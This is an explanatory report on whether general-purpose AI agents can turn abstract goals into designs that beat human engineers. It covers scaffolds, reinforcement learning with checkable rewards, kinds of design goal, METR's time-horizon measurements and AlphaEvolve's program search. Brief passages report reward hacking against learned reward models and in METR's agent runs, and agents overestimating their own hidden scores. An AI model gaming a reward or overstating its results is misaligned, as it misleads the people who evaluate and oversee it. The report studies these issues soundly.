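# Whether general-purpose AI can be given abstract goals and outperform humans on open-ended design tasks

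## What the question asks

General-purpose artificial intelligence is software that can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, drawing a picture or writing a computer program, without being redesigned for each one. Some of these systems now do engineering work. A person states a goal in ordinary words, and the system plans, acts, checks the result and tries again, sometimes for many hours. The question is whether a general-purpose system can take an abstract goal, one that leaves most of the decisions open, and produce a design at least as good as a skilled engineer's. The design might be for a program, a chip, an aircraft or a way of running a warehouse.

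An AI system that makes a program run twice as fast has outperformed the people who wrote it in one respect, but a person chose the program, chose speed as the thing to improve, and provided a way to measure it. The answer to the question depends heavily on how much of this preparation people have already done.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that performs a variety of tasks, whereas a specialised system serves one function or domain. The chess computer Deep Blue is the standard example of a specialised system. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The builders of a specialised system decide its purpose before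 it runs, so they deserve part of the credit for its successes.

In this report, a general-purpose model is one that its developers trained on broad data and that people can use for many kinds of task, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The boundary between general-purpose and specialised models is blurry, and the Safety Report uses the term more broadly. It counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to neighbouring tasks.

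A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The scaffold (some researchers call it a harness) is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to allocate its time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop on a bug-fixing task. The user provides a failing test. The model writes a line of reasoning and requests a tool, a command that runs the test. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the model. In later rounds, the model requests tools to read the source files, edit one and run the test again. The loop ends when all the tests pass.

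The choice of scaffold affects results quite a lot for older models, but the effect looks smaller for newer ones. In software repair figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. In *PhysDesignBench*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran each of two recent models in two scaffolds on 16 optical design tasks. Changing the scaffold moved the average scores by less than three points, though the lighter scaffold used 63% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) with one model and 38% fewer with the other. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold on 50 repair tasks, using the same model throughout. They found no significant improvement, though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

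All of these are general scaffolds, which contain no plan for any particular problem. A scaffold written for a single problem may specify which approaches the model should try and how to compare them, in which case a person has done part of the design.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, its weights, whenever its output is wrong. A later stage shapes what the model is good at. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Where the score comes from an automatic check, the usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term from *Tulu 3* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a simple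 version of the recipe:

1. The developers choose a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical result or a coding problem with test cases.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts.
3. A fixed rule compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against the tests, and assigns a reward.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
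5. It changes the weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and the others less so.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. Nobody shows the model how to reason, yet DeepSeek's model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

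The DeepSeek researchers expected machines to surpass people at any task that a program can judge well, however complex, but expected trouble where no reliable judge exists, as in writing. This bears directly on design. Developers can train a second model to imitate human preferences and use it to score outputs. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that such a reward model needs no reference answers and can score open-ended conversation. But the model in training can find outputs that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek's team saw enough reward hacking that it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training.

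Other researchers try to create a way to check quality. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) notes that nobody has a verifier for the real quality of a summary, and turns the task into a game with a hidden spy. A program can then check the other players' guesses against the spy's known identity. This gives an unambiguous reward for something close to summary quality, though it may not be close enough.

Even an ordinary task with a checkable result takes work to prepare. *UI-Mate* (2026), on training agents to operate computers, requires a starting state, an example of the finished state, and a checker that returns 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Writing these by hand is laborious, so *UI-Mate* automates it, but then has to test whether the checker verifies that the instruction was followed or only that the result matches the example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical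 review, adds that automatic rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

Models should therefore improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check. The limited measurements available fit this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three weighted towards programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

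### Where a general agent gets its goal

Even the best-known formal definition of general intelligence relies on a supplied reward, which suggests that the need for one is not just a quirk of current training methods that a more general intelligence would outgrow. Legg and Hutter surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then had to specify how the agent learns its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one. Explaining it in language was "too strong an assumption" about what an agent can understand, since explanation does not work well even with a dog. They settled on a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives along with its other observations and that indicates how good its situation is.

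Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins, worth a dollar together, after a correct guess. Nobody needs to explain the aim to the agent. It learns from the payments to guess one head, or to change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. The general measure adds up such performances:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, and is the disputed part of the measure. K cannot be computed exactly, and *A Decision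 Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the measure's breadth but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The reward comes from the environment μ however the environments are weighted, so an agent could achieve the highest possible intelligence score Υ without ever having to work out what counts as success. Language is now much less of an obstacle because people state goals to agents in ordinary sentences, but a sentence can convey a goal without providing an ongoing measure of progress towards it.

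The framework can formally cover this case by treating the person who wrote the sentence as part of the environment and that person's eventual satisfaction as the reward. Legg and Hutter hold that seemingly any problem fits their scheme. This changes little for a designer, because the person judges the work only once, perhaps months later, and the designer has to anticipate that judgment throughout the work.

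### The parts of a design goal

Whoever supplies the reward may also supply other parts of the problem. *SciDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for scientific design, defines each problem with a description that includes numerical targets and constraints, a simulator that turns a design into an outcome, a function that scores the outcome, and a final check for success. For engineering in general, the main parts are the measure of success, the constraints, the space of possible designs and the means of testing.

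In the tasks of Momeni and colleagues, experts supply nearly all four. In one task, the agent must design a device that separates light into four channels by wavelength, using optical rings that small heaters tune. The experts specify the function, the physical limits and the performance objective, and they write a starter design and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates automatically. The agent can use the evaluator a limited number of times. It has only to choose a design from a space that a person has defined, though that space can be vast. One in the benchmark has 6,000 sites, each with or without a tiny hole, which allows 2 to the power of 6,000 patterns.

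In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973), one of the founders of AI research, listed the features of a well-structured problem. They include a definite test for any proposed solution, a space that can represent every state the solver might consider, and an accurate model of how actions change the world. House design has almost none of these features. The client mentions a family size and a budget, which don't provide a definite test of a design. The architect may consider a geodesic dome or an A-frame, in timber, concrete or ice, and can add new alternatives at any point, so the space of options isn't fixed in advance. Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly, and Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

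The designer may also have to devise some of the tests. In one task from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), an agent must design an electric aircraft. It receives a brief, a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, but it cannot run the simulator that will grade the result over 34 hidden flights. Instead, it has to measure parts with a limited budget, write its own models of the physics and make a few practice flights. Across the tasks that allow the comparison, agents scored on average 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they could test, and when asked to predict their hidden scores, they overestimated them by an average of 21 points. Judging one's own design seems to be a separate skill from improving it, and that skill isn't needed when the goal comes with a complete evaluator.

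### Four kinds of goal

Goals fall into four kinds, depending on who supplies these parts. A scored goal is a number to raise or lower, with an evaluator that computes it. A specified goal is behaviour to reproduce or tests to pass. A brief states a goal in ordinary language, and a client or expert judges the result. A broad aim leaves open what to make and how to recognise success.

A grocery shop might have an old program that works out each night what to reorder. The owner might ask an agent for any of four things.

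| Kind of goal | Request | Measure of success | Constraints | Space of designs | Means of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored goal | Cut this program's running time | Owner: seconds | Owner: same output | Versions of this program | Owner: a timer and a comparison of outputs |
| Specified goal | Reproduce this program | Owner: matching behaviour | Owner | Any program that behaves the same way | Owner: the old program or a set of tests |
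| Brief | Build our shop a stock system | Owner's judgement, mostly unwritten | Owner in part; the agent must discover the rest | Any stock system | Agent during the work, owner at the end |
| Broad aim | Reduce the shop's waste | Agent must propose one | Agent must discover them | Anything, including no software | Agent |

With the scored goal, the agent may be very inventive about algorithms, but it gets a score for every idea within minutes. With the specified goal, it can choose a new language and internal structure, and when it is unsure what the program should do with a negative quantity, it can run the old program to find out. For the stock system, it has no such reference to check. The owner may not know until the system is in use whether it should track sell-by dates, or whether the Saturday staff will use a screen that takes six taps per delivery, so the agent has to ask or guess.

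"Reduce the shop's waste" doesn't even specify what to design. A better ordering program might help, and so might a second bread delivery, smaller packs or a discount shelf at six o'clock. The agent also has to decide what waste means. If it counts kilograms in the bin, it can reach zero by selling nothing fresh, which the owner wouldn't want. "Abstract goal" in the original question refers to this end of the table, mainly broad aims but also briefs to the extent that they leave the important choices open.

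The kinds overlap, and one job can pass through several of them. Once the agent has chosen fewer unsold loaves as the target and a new ordering rule as the method, the remaining task is close to a scored goal. Simon thought this happens everywhere. In his view, the world presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured only "in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". He quotes an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord names the speed, range, guns and armour he would like, and some fourteen departments then work in turn on the engines, magazines, torpedoes and wireless. Each department has a fairly well-structured problem, even though designing the whole ship is an ill-structured one.

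From this Simon argued that machines need no new kind of mechanism for ill-structured problems. A solver of small, clear problems would be enough if it worked with a memory that kept supplying new requirements and options as the design took shape. This is a fair argument that there is no obstacle in principle, and an agent that alternates between reading and acting closely resembles the system he sketched. But the argument does not show how good the resulting designs will be. Simon himself described the typical failure, in which a later decision undoes a requirement that the designer met earlier and has since forgotten.

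He also resisted the idea that all the real work of solving a problem lies in structuring it. He and Allen Newell had argued that, if it did, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse its structure for the rest. But he granted that structuring takes much of the effort. How much it takes is central to this report's question, because most tests of AI start with problems that are already structured. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI research in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, noting that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue.

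### What abstractness is not

A design task can be open-ended without having an abstract goal. An open-ended design task has many acceptable solutions, no known best one, and choices that the instructions do not settle. Most engineering is like this. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, does not compare results with a single reference, because industrial products rarely have one correct answer. *EngiAgent* (2026) describes open-ended engineering problems as having competing objectives, changing requirements and interdependent constraints. A person can still give such a task a fixed measure of success, as Momeni and colleagues do by scoring their optical devices.

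A task's length is also distinct from how abstract its goal is. Agents are commonly measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Rewriting a million lines of code in another language could occupy a team for a year, yet the goal is fully specified if the old program and its tests are available. "Reduce the shop's waste" is a more abstract goal, but it might take only an afternoon if the solution is to move the bread delivery.

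A difficult or loosely worded goal is not necessarily abstract either. "Make it faster" is vague, but asking the owner one question turns it into a scored goal. A broad aim can remain abstract after any number of such questions, because the owner does not have the answers. Cole and colleagues observe that even a clearly stated goal can leave decisions to judgement, such as which conditions the design must handle and how much evidence is enough to show that it is ready.

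Two cases do not fit these definitions neatly. The first is a programming contest with a published scoring rule. The organisers might want a program that plans delivery routes, and score it by total distance on maps the contestants have not seen. This is an open-ended design task, because nobody knows the best program and contestants can use any method. It still has a scored goal, because the organisers have fixed what counts as good. Since the maps are hidden, contestants have to do a little of the testing themselves, on maps they invent. Winning such a contest would show that an AI system has real skill at design, but very little about how it would handle the shop owner's request.

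The second is a mathematical proof. If someone has written the theorem in a formal language, a proof checker can accept or reject any attempt. Proving it is therefore a specified goal and a verifiable task, meaning that a program can quickly check whether it has been done. Finding the proof may still take great ingenuity. Simon noted that a problem can be hopeless in its original terms but easy once the solver brings in ideas from elsewhere, and that nobody can list those ideas in advance. AI systems have solved longstanding mathematical problems, so they can evidently do some of this. But any valid proof will do, so the solver need not weigh one good proof against another, as an engineer must with designs. Deciding which theorem is worth proving is a different task, because no checker exists for it, and a mathematician looking for such a theorem has a broad aim.

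## What it means to outperform human engineers

A claim that an AI system outperforms human engineers must specify which engineers it refers to, how much time and money each side gets, whether a result is one attempt or the best of many, and whether the engineers may use AI. Changing any one of these conditions can change which side does better.

### The terms of a comparison

METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, gave issues from its own codebase to the engineers who maintained the code and to the outside contractors it usually times as its human baseline. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster, which Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, treats as strong evidence against METR's published figures. At those rates, a job that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. An agent that finished in two hours would be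 faster than the contractor but slower than the maintainer.

Comparing an agent with an engineer on equal time is also very different from comparing them on equal money. Suppose an engineer costs $800 a day and one run of an agent costs $20. A day's budget then buys 40 runs, and if each run has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of them will succeed about 99% of the time. This is a legitimate way to work when the goal is scored, because the evaluator picks out the good run automatically. It doesn't suit a shop owner who wants a stock system and would have to try out the 40 results by hand.

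A model's repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. A model that fails at a task once will often fail again, so extra attempts help less than they would if the attempts were independent.

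If the engineers can use AI, the human baseline changes as their AI tools improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours. This was a pilot on one task, but an agent that beats an engineer using an older assistant could still lose to the same engineer using a newer one.

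### RE-Bench and the time budget

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, is the best illustration of how much these terms matter, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It set seven machine-learning engineering tasks. One was to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script without changing what it did, and another was to write a faster version of a low-level program for a graphics chip. These were open-ended design tasks, each with a starting point and a scoring rule. The researchers scaled the scores so that the starting point counted as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

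With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Whether the agents outperformed the experts therefore depended on the time allowed. The agents improved quickly at first and then made little progress, whereas the experts gained more from extra time. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the longest comparison changed the number of attempts as well as the time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also notes that RE-Bench allowed the experts to use language models.

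It is no longer safe to conclude that AI agents beat people only on short coding and optimisation tasks and that people will win on any that take a full day, though this was reasonable in 2024. By early 2026, METR's set contained 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

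The qualification "the skilled people METR tested" matters because the maintainers were much faster than the contractors. But the contractors are competent professionals, and there is now direct evidence that agents can outperform such people on well-measured software work.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A score on one task doesn't combine easily with a score on another. METR's time horizon gets round this by placing all tasks on a single scale, the working time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for its earlier task sets:

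1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear criteria that a program can check.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that people who needed two hours and eight hours give a task length of four. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
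3. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking among the runs and rescore where necessary, so the horizon depends partly on how they count a cheat.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

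The curve has the formula

P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. Every doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b).

If an agent's 50% horizon h is 27 hours and b is, for illustration, 0.6, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.4 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so b(log2 h − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, and halving 27 hours that many times leaves about 5.4 hours. By the same calculation, the agent would succeed 35% of the time on 54-hour tasks and 95% of the time on one-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes, although METR doesn't publish 99% horizons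 because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. The 50% figure is therefore of little use to an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so it reveals less than it seems to about whether an agent can do a particular job. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

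This procedure uses people's attempts to set the difficulty of the tasks and leaves failed attempts out of the average, so it doesn't really compare people with the agent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a more direct comparison, which also fits a success curve for the human contractors and finds the longest tasks on which the agent is still more reliable than they are. The length of these tasks doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is closer to what most people mean by "better than a human", but it may be fragile. A contractor can abandon a long task out of boredom or because it falls outside their speciality, and the method would count that as human unreliability.

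### From one hour to 27

The horizon belongs to a set of tasks as much as to a model. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the original set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. Some estimates moved a lot:

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
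| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so the trend steepened. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

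The revised set then became too easy for models as well. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the set had few tasks left that the model could not do. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update therefore added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months for 2019 to 2025. The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR had calculated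 for models since 2024, but this isn't evidence of a slowdown because both the tasks and the models differ.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, normally some 40 hours. This is longer than the 27-hour figure, most likely because the two figures come from different tasks. The 27 hours is a result on the harder new tasks alone, while the work week fits the overall trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in early 2025 and doubling every 3.6 months gives roughly 40 hours by September 2026. This explanation is an inference, but a change of tasks has produced a similar gap before, when GPT-5's time horizon grew by more than half after METR changed its tasks.

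### How far to trust the human times

This scale depends on how long tasks take people, but METR has few measured times for long tasks. In the set of 228, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The main obstacle is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

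METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption and carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be about 12 hours or about 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

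Nguyen and Fithian examined another assumption behind METR's curve, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks and let the data determine the relationship. It was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Witkin reports that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which may partly explain why difficulty rose so little in that range.

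The correction mostly affects GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. But they warn that tasks longer than the existing ones could also have flat or steep stretches, and this warning applies to the range METR has just entered.

Witkin makes broader objections. In the part of METR's original task set that covers most of the range, there were about three successful human attempts per task. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. As many as two thirds of those tasks may also have been public in some form, so they could have been in models' training data. METR agrees that its human times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task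 than someone doing it as part of their job. Leaving out failed human attempts biases the estimates the other way, because failures suggest that a task is harder than the successful times imply. When ErnestScribbler included them, horizons rose by 28–47%.

If every human time were too long by a factor of 5, the low end of the maintainers' advantage, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to about 5 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would make up the difference in eight months, or in fifteen months if the factor were 18. A uniform error would therefore delay the milestones by about a year without changing the growth rate. Witkin argues that the error isn't uniform, because expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true growth slower. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias with the opposite effect, that METR gave harder tasks to more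 skilled people, but could not test it without more data.

These criticisms weaken the evidence for rapid growth less than they weaken any single horizon estimate. Only a large bias that increased steadily with task length could reduce a rise from minutes to a day or more to a modest one. A claim such as "this model can do 27 hours of an engineer's work" is much weaker, and it does not hold if the engineer already knows the code.

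Cotra doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but a project of several months is usually a collection of smaller jobs, so an agent that can manage 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She expects this to work only in part, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for others to carry out might itself take two months. In Simon's battleship example, much of the design takes place during that division.

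Another criticism concerns the tasks. METR acknowledged in its original paper that automatic scoring tends to "reduce task open-endedness", that few of the tasks punish a single mistake, and that the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Its researchers rated the tasks for messiness on 16 factors, and no model tested at that time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That result is out of date, but METR later found that performance drops substantially when scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. In the November update, models were still weaker on tasks that called for judgement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work, though an extrapolation is easier to criticize than a measurement. The 27-hour figure is evidence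 about scored tasks with specified goals, where someone has already decided what counts as success.

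## Searching for better programs when the goal is a score

When a goal has an evaluator, a computer can produce thousands of candidate designs, measure each one and build on the best. Engineers used this method for decades before language models existed. Language models have extended it to many more problems, and it has produced some of the clearest cases of AI improving on expert work.

### Automated design before language models

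Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, scores them, and creates new ones by randomly altering the better ones or swapping parts between them. A NASA team used a related method to design an antenna for three small satellites that launched in 2006. The algorithm built antennas from commands such as "extend the wire" and "turn", and a simulator calculated the signal from each. The best design looked like a bent paperclip. When the planned orbit changed, the team revised the scoring and produced a new antenna in about a month. But the engineers supplied the signal requirements, the simulator and the wire-building commands, so the algorithm could only produce wire antennas.

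Superoptimisers, which date from the 1980s, look for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as an existing one. Early versions tried every sequence in order of length. The user supplied only the original code and a way to check that the replacement matched it. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so exhaustive search worked only for tiny programs.

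AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, used reinforcement learning to find ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. Its developers turned this problem into a game and trained a neural network to play it, so the system could do nothing else.

FunSearch, from the same company in 2023, used a language model to write changes to a program. Genetic programming needs handwritten rules for altering programs, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) note in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of a field. A language model can often suggest sensible changes to code without them. But FunSearch could evolve only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. Users had to write the rest of the program and an evaluator that ran in 20 minutes or less on one processor, and a search took millions of outputs from the model.

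### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses general-purpose Gemini models and can evolve hundreds of lines of code in any programming language. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more numbers to maximise. The rest of the program stays fixed. The marked code can start out very crude, for example as a function that always returns the same number. The main loop is short:

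```
database = [starting program and its scores]
until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick programs from database
    prompt = background + examples with their scores + parent
    edits = language_model(prompt)
    child = parent with the edits applied
    scores = evaluate(child), stopping early if it fails an easy test
    if child is promising: add child and its scores to database
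return the best program in database
```

The prompt includes several earlier programs with their scores as evidence of what has worked. Users can add equations or research papers, and the model can write some of its own instructions, which evolve in a separate database. The model replies with a list of edits, each containing an exact passage of the existing code and its replacement. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

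Evaluating a candidate can take up to about 100 hours of computing time, so evaluation happens in stages. New programs first run on small, easy tests, and only those that do well move on to harder ones. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity.

If AlphaEvolve always built on the highest-scoring program, its database would soon fill with near-copies of that program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system keeps variety by maintaining several separate populations, called islands, and by keeping the best program of each type, where types may differ in features such as length or complexity. A mediocre program can survive because it is unusual, and later programs can build on an idea in it.

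An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the grocery shop wants to send out its orders in as few crates as possible, and each crate holds 10 kg. The evaluator first runs a quick test with two items to check that the program packs everything. It then gives the program eight items weighing 3, 8, 6, 2, 5, 7, 4 and 5 kg, in that order, and returns minus the number of crates used, because AlphaEvolve maximises scores.

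| Generation | Program | Parent | Packing rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | None | Fill one crate; when an item does not fit, close the crate and open another | −6 |
| 1 | B | A | As A, but leave out any item that does not fit | Fails the quick test |
| 1 | C | A | Try every crate already in use before opening another | −5 |
| 2 | D | A | As A, but pack the heaviest items first | −5 |
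| 3 | E | D, with C as an example | Pack the heaviest items first and try every crate already in use | −4 |

In generation 2, the system went back to A even though C was better, and the resulting program, D, only equalled C. The database kept both C and D because they work differently. In generation 3, the model received both programs and combined their ideas, which gave crates of 8 + 2, 7 + 3, 6 + 4 and 5 + 5. No program can beat this, because the items weigh 40 kg in total.

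Program E might do worse on another order, so a real evaluator would use many orders and keep some back for a final check. The search also optimizes only for what the shop included in the score. If an order includes bleach and bread, program E may well put them in the same crate.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that uses complex numbers to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

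Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works on blocks. A program can cut a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, cut each block in the same way, and so on down to single numbers. The work for an n×n matrix then grows roughly as n to the power of about 2.7925 (log₄ 48), compared with about 2.8074 (log₄ 49) for Strassen's method.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard version, which gradually adjusts a set of coefficients. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points, then recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the program, including a different way of updating the coefficients, random noise to encourage exploration, and a penalty that pushed the coefficients towards whole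 and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to such values so that the final method was exact. The same approach beat the best known count for 14 matrix sizes. The count for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one, for example, fell from 66 to 63.

Novikov and colleagues describe the 4×4 result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" after 56 years, and the qualification matters. AlphaTensor had already reached 47 multiplications in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. And if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as with ordinary numbers, people had equalled or beaten 48 half a century earlier. Shmuel Winograd's method takes 48, according to cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* (2022). Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 for any kind of number that can be halved, according to MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*,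 and Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed the need for halving.

These methods rely on a trick. If a₁ and a₂ come from a row of one matrix and b₁ and b₂ from a column of the other, then

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

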